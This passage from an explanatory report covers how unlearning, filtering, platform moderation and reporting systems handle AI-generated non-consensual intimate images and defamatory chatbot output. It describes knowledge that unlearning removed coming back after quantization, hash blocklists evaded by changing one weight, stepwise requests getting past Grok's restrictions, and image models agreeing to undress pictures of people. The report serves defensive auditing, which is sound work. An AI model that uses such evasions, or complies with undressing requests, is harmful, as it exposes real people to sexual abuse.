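Companies often round off the numbers inside a model to make it cheaper to run, and this compression can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. The models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after heavy rounding. Unlearning may change a number only slightly, say from 0.52 to 0.47, and rounding to one decimal place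 erases that change because both numbers become 0.5.

Leaving the material out of the training data from the start works better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons before training its models. The models resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on it, but they could still use the same information when it appeared in a prompt. Likewise, a chatbot that had never learned Colette's name could repeat the accusation from a web page it had just found.

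In Colette's case, unlearning is safest when added to a narrow filter. If the model runs only on the company's servers, only the developer can round off its weights, which it may do to save money. The developer should ask the model the employer's question again after every such change.

### Models that people have already downloaded

All these fixes depend on the developer controlling the model. Once people have downloaded a copy, they can skip updates and remove filters.

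Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how little a recall can achieve. Stanford's report on LAION-5B recommended that companies stop distributing models trained on that dataset where feasible. In 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models (PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024)). But an analysis cited by Portnoff and Simpson found that in November of that year, it was still the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web sites devoted to child sexual abuse.

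The sites that host such models can still remove them. When Civitai confirms a complaint, it removes the model, adds the model's hash to a list and blocks anyone from uploading it again. It also searches its existing collection every day. By spring 2025, it had removed 282 models that could produce CSAM and put 15 back with added safeguards. If the list uses cryptographic hashes, however, changing a single number in the model would get it past the check.

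Civitai asks people who report a model for proof that it made the picture. Ingrid has only the picture, so she couldn't supply that proof. She could describe what the model does and let Civitai test it on an invented face.

#### What people asked for on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also runs "Spaces", small web apps that let visitors use a model without downloading it. The AI Forensics study *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined them in three ways.

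They first collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produced pictures or video. It found checks on the output in 3% and checks on prompts or uploaded pictures in none. The audit covered nearly 500 Spaces but could have missed safeguards outside the code, such as those built into a model.

They then tested that possibility on the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces by giving each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to make the person topless. Seven of the nine models did so.

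Finally, they set up image-editing Spaces of their own and recorded what visitors asked for. The Spaces returned only an error message. In a week, they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Another AI model classified these, and the researchers checked some of the results by hand.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
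| Undressing or sexualising the person shown | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets in 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person, so most of the people shown either were private individuals like Ingrid or didn't exist. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the pictures were already AI-generated.

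Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use. That seems too confident, because someone who got an error message may have tried several wordings, each counted as a separate request, and people with ordinary requests may have preferred better-known Spaces. The study does show that hundreds of sexual requests can reach unadvertised tools within a week.

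Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there built to make pornographic images of female celebrities. The company reportedly said it couldn't filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain why, and how a person shown in such a picture could notify it.

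The platform may not need to read every prompt. In August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images. Hugging Face could run a similar test before a Space opens and again when someone complains. Ingrid would then need to send only the Space's address.

Closing a Space stops people from using the model there. If the maker of Ingrid's app has already copied the model to its own servers, the app will keep working.

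## Testing whether a reporting system works

A company can acknowledge every report it receives through a form without removing any of the reported pictures. Ingrid would have trouble proving this because she sees only what happens to her own report. Researchers can check by filing many reports about harmless material and recording what happens to each one.

### The 2024 audit of X

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, compared two ways of reporting an intimate picture on X. They generated nude pictures of five women who don't exist and posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts. They reported the posts from five accounts under X's policy on non-consensual nudity, and the posts from the other five as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material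 promptly. They then watched the posts for three weeks.

| | Reported as non-consensual nudity | Reported as copyright infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 0 (0%) | 25 (100%) |
| Time to removal | Still online after 21 days | 20.3 hours on average, 25 at most |
| What happened to the accounts | Nothing | X temporarily suspended all five |
| Personal details required | Name, email address, official ID | Name, email address, street address |

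X removed all the pictures of each invented woman within minutes of one another, so the 25 removals may have been closer to five decisions. Even if they were, a difference of five out of five versus none out of five is hard to explain by chance.

The two sets of reports differed in more than their legal basis. The copyright message was longer, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a short one. The nudity form required official identification, which the invented woman didn't have. If X ignores reports without a genuine ID, a real victim might have had more success. The posts averaged about eight views each, and X may respond differently to a picture that thousands of people have seen.

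Copyright wouldn't have been much use to Ingrid anyway. The photographer normally owns the copyright, and she didn't take the wedding photo. X also forwards a copyright complaint, including the reporter's name and street address, to the person who posted the picture. A companion paper, *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), argues that the DMCA is a poor remedy for this kind of abuse.

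In a trial run before the audit, reporting one post didn't remove a second copy of the same picture, even one on the same account, so users would have had to report each copy separately.

### Evidence since the Take It Down Act

The audit's lead author says in an article by Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has legally required platforms to act on the kind of report that X ignored. It isn't clear whether this has worked, because nobody appears to have repeated the audit and published the results since then.

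Repeating the test would be awkward because the Act requires a good-faith statement about consent. An invented woman can't make that statement, and a volunteer who had agreed to take part couldn't make it honestly. Researchers would probably need the platform or the FTC to agree to the test first.

Checking whether a platform has a reporting form is easier than testing whether the form works. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a review of 16 apps and platforms in the week before the law's deadline. Indicator found a way to report a fake nude on every platform except Apple's App Store, although Bluesky accepted reports only from people with an account. Indicator didn't test whether any of the forms led to a removal.

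The FTC opened its complaints site on May 19, but it doesn't appear to have published the number of complaints or sued a platform for missing the 48-hour deadline. The platforms have better data, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks them to publish how many requests they receive and reject, how long removal takes, how many removals they reverse and how many different people the requests concern. The Act doesn't require any of this, but platforms can clearly publish some of it, since Automattic's *Government Information Requests* already gives the median time Tumblr took to confirm and act on certain reports from governments.

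Researchers can also check, without filing any reports, whether a fix has held. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected two million public conversations with Grok on X between February 19 and March 27, weeks after xAI's January restrictions. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of them. They estimate that about 3% of the image conversations they could analyse, or roughly 1,500, contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent. Private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the targets.

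The restrictions hadn't solved the problem, but the study can't show how much they reduced it, because it has no comparable figure from before January. The 3% figure could also be too low, because the images from 1,436 conversations had become unavailable, and X may have removed some of them for being abusive. If all the missing images were abusive, the true share would be about 5.7%.

The requests are useful to anyone designing a test because many users asked for a series of small changes, such as a more revealing outfit or a different pose. A company that tested only the request "undress her" could conclude that its fix worked while people still got similar pictures in three steps.

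### What to measure

Removal is only one of the results that matter:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of affected people who can file | People who complete a report, divided by those who want to | A survey of users leaves out Ingrid and Colette |
| Time to first reply | Median hours until someone responds to what the report says | An automatic thank-you arrives instantly |
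| Time to action | Median hours until removal or another fix, counting unresolved reports as still waiting | An average of successful cases hides the ignored ones |
| Recurrence after the fix | Share of fixed cases in which the harm returns within a set time, such as 30 days | Nobody may be looking for new copies |
| Wrongful blocks | Lawful items blocked, as a share of all blocks | Many people never appeal |
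| Private data per report | What the company collects, who can see it and for how long | One passport scan can matter more than ten harmless fields |
| Confirmed leaks | Reports that reached someone who shouldn't have seen them | Zero may mean that nobody checked |

A platform that removed one picture in an hour and ignored 99 others could truthfully publish an average removal time of one hour. Testers also need to use an account that didn't file the report when they check whether a picture was removed. According to Harlan and colleagues, TikTok and X hide a reported post from the reporter while leaving it visible to others during the review, so Ingrid could easily think the picture was gone.

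The number of reports is of little use by itself, because it may rise when abuse increases or when the company makes its form easier to find, and it may fall because people have given up. NCMEC's Take It Down service received more than 48,000 reports in 2023, according to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*. The site also had over two million page views, but these figures don't show how many visitors wanted to report something and couldn't, or how many pictures were taken down.

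One person may also file several reports. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a UK domestic abuse charity, in which 41% of people who reported intimate image abuse did so more than three times to get a reply. A platform that ignores reports can therefore receive more of them than one that replies.

### A worked example with 1,000 reports

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reports in a month, each about a different picture. Of these pictures, 900 are abusive and 100 are lawful but were reported by people who were mistaken or lying. Moderators remove 880 of the abusive pictures and 70 of the lawful ones, so the platform can announce a removal rate of 95%.

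It then compares new uploads with the hashes of the pictures it removed. Over the next 30 days, nobody tries to repost half of the 880 abusive pictures. People make five attempts to repost each of the other 440, and the software catches 80% of these copies. The chance that at least one of five copies gets through is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

so about 296 of the 440 pictures reappear.

| Result | Number |
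|---|---|
| Abusive pictures removed | 880 of 900 |
| Attempts to repost them | 2,200 |
| Copies caught | 1,760 |
| Copies missed | 440 |
| Abusive pictures that reappear at least once | About 296 |
| Abusive pictures that stay off the platform | About 584 of 900 (65%) |
| Lawful pictures removed after a report | 70 |
| Lawful uploads blocked by a false match | 60 |
| Appeals | 50 |
| Pictures restored | 40 |

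About a third of the people with genuine complaints either never got the picture removed or saw it come back. If they report all 440 missed copies and the platform removes every one, these reappearances raise its published removal rate to 1,390 out of 1,440, or 96.5%. Counting people instead of reports would avoid this.

Counting successful appeals also understates the number of mistakes. The platform wrongly blocked 130 pictures but restored only 40, so the count would miss 90 mistakes.

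If a looser threshold let the software catch 95% of copies, about 100 pictures would reappear instead of 296, but the software would make more than 60 false matches. The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, but a cropped version that gets through once will probably get through again. In practice, fewer pictures might reappear, but each would reappear more often.

### Testing without hurting anyone

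#### Synthetic reports

Testing with pictures of invented people spares real victims, but an image generator can produce a face that matches a real person's. Li and colleagues ran each picture through face recognition software and several reverse image searches, and used only those that didn't resemble a real person. The pictures showed women in their mid-20s to mid-30s. Testers shouldn't use pictures of anyone who might look under 18, even if the person is invented.

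Consenting adults can test the parts of a system that don't require a false statement, such as whether they can find the form and understand the questions. Even these tasks can be difficult. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which volunteers pretending to report non-consensual pornography struggled to start describing the abuse. Someone reporting real abuse will probably find it even harder to start with an empty text box.

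In Colette's case, the developer can ask the chatbot the employer's question 100 times in different wordings. If the false conviction never appears, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because a chatbot that repeated it in 3% of answers would still leave it out of all 100 about 5% of the time. For Rhys's case, the developer needs to simulate long conversations instead.

#### Seeded files

A platform can put the hash of a harmless picture, say of a lamp, on a private test list. Its staff can then upload 200 resized, cropped or recompressed copies and count how many the software misses. Uploading photographs of 200 other lamps would give them some idea of how often it makes false matches.

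Outsiders shouldn't run this test on StopNCII's real list, since submitting a picture of a lamp would break its rules. They could ask a partner company to run it and publish the results.

#### Network traffic

A tester can fairly easily check whether a hashing service keeps pictures on the user's device, as promised. The tester selects a harmless picture and uses the browser's developer tools to see what leaves the device. A PDQ hash is 64 characters long, while a photograph may be several megabytes, so an upload of the whole picture would be obvious. An upload of a small thumbnail would not be obvious, so the tester should account for everything the page sends, including data sent to advertising or analytics companies.

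*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* reports part of this test for NCMEC's service. The researchers found PDQ software in the page's code, and the part of the hash that the site displayed matched the output of their own copy of PDQ. A check like this covers only the version of the page that the tester used, and it can't show what happens to a hash after NCMEC receives it.

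#### Deletion

A tester can check deletion by filing a report with invented details, asking the company to delete it, and then asking what data the company still holds. EU and UK law gives people a right to see their personal data, so a volunteer there could run this test under their real name. The company's answer may leave out backups, which only an auditor with access to its systems could check.

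The tester can also use a new email address for each report. If a stranger writes to that address, someone has probably passed it on. With a seeded file, staff can remove the lamp picture's hash from the list and upload the picture again. If the software still blocks it, a copy of the hash remains.

### What survivors say

Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who had reported intimate images to platforms for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*. They found the reporting processes hostile, opaque and ineffective, with forms too narrow for what had happened. Every survivor interviewed for a 2026 report by Equality Now and the Sexual Violence Prevention Association (SVPA) had seen abusive material reposted repeatedly. People whose reports worked the first time may be less likely to volunteer for such interviews, so these studies can't show how common the problems are.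 But they do show problems that a removal rate doesn't measure, such as hostile reporting processes and repeated reposting.

Survivors have also criticised the UK's new hash-matching measure. STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* (2026) quotes Zoe Watts and Amanda Stanhope, whose former partners raped them while they were unconscious. Both called the measure a step forward. But Watts said that women who later realise they were drugged feel they have to search the internet for pictures of themselves, and that sites and moderators should be responsible for this instead.

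Ofcom's Jess Smith replied that a victim would need to report a picture only once, because every site covered by the measure could then receive its hash. That would spare Ingrid a lot of work, although a cropped copy might still get through. Smith's reply doesn't answer Watts, because a woman who only suspects a picture exists has no file to hash. Ofcom also admitted that companies' compliance was "not where we would want it to be".

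Refuge welcomed the measure but said monitoring how companies apply it would be critical. It wants the government to turn Ofcom's wider guidance on protecting women and girls into an enforceable code.

Some people may not file a report because they fear that someone could link a hash to them. A service could measure how many visitors leave when it asks them to create a hash, and ask volunteers why. It shouldn't promise that no one could ever link a hash to a person, but it can say which identifying details it stores with the hash.

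People who do file a report want to know what came of it. Facebook reported in *A Research-Based Approach to Protecting Intimate Images* (2019) that victims wanted fast but personal responses. Yet in Refuge's 2022 study, over half of those who reported intimate image abuse heard nothing from the platform. None of the seven services that Harlan and colleagues examined in 2026 gave a clear timetable or a way to ask follow-up questions.

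Ingrid needs more than "We have reviewed your report." If her case page showed that the forum had removed the picture at 2:10 p.m. on Tuesday and had since blocked two copies, she could stop checking the forum every night.
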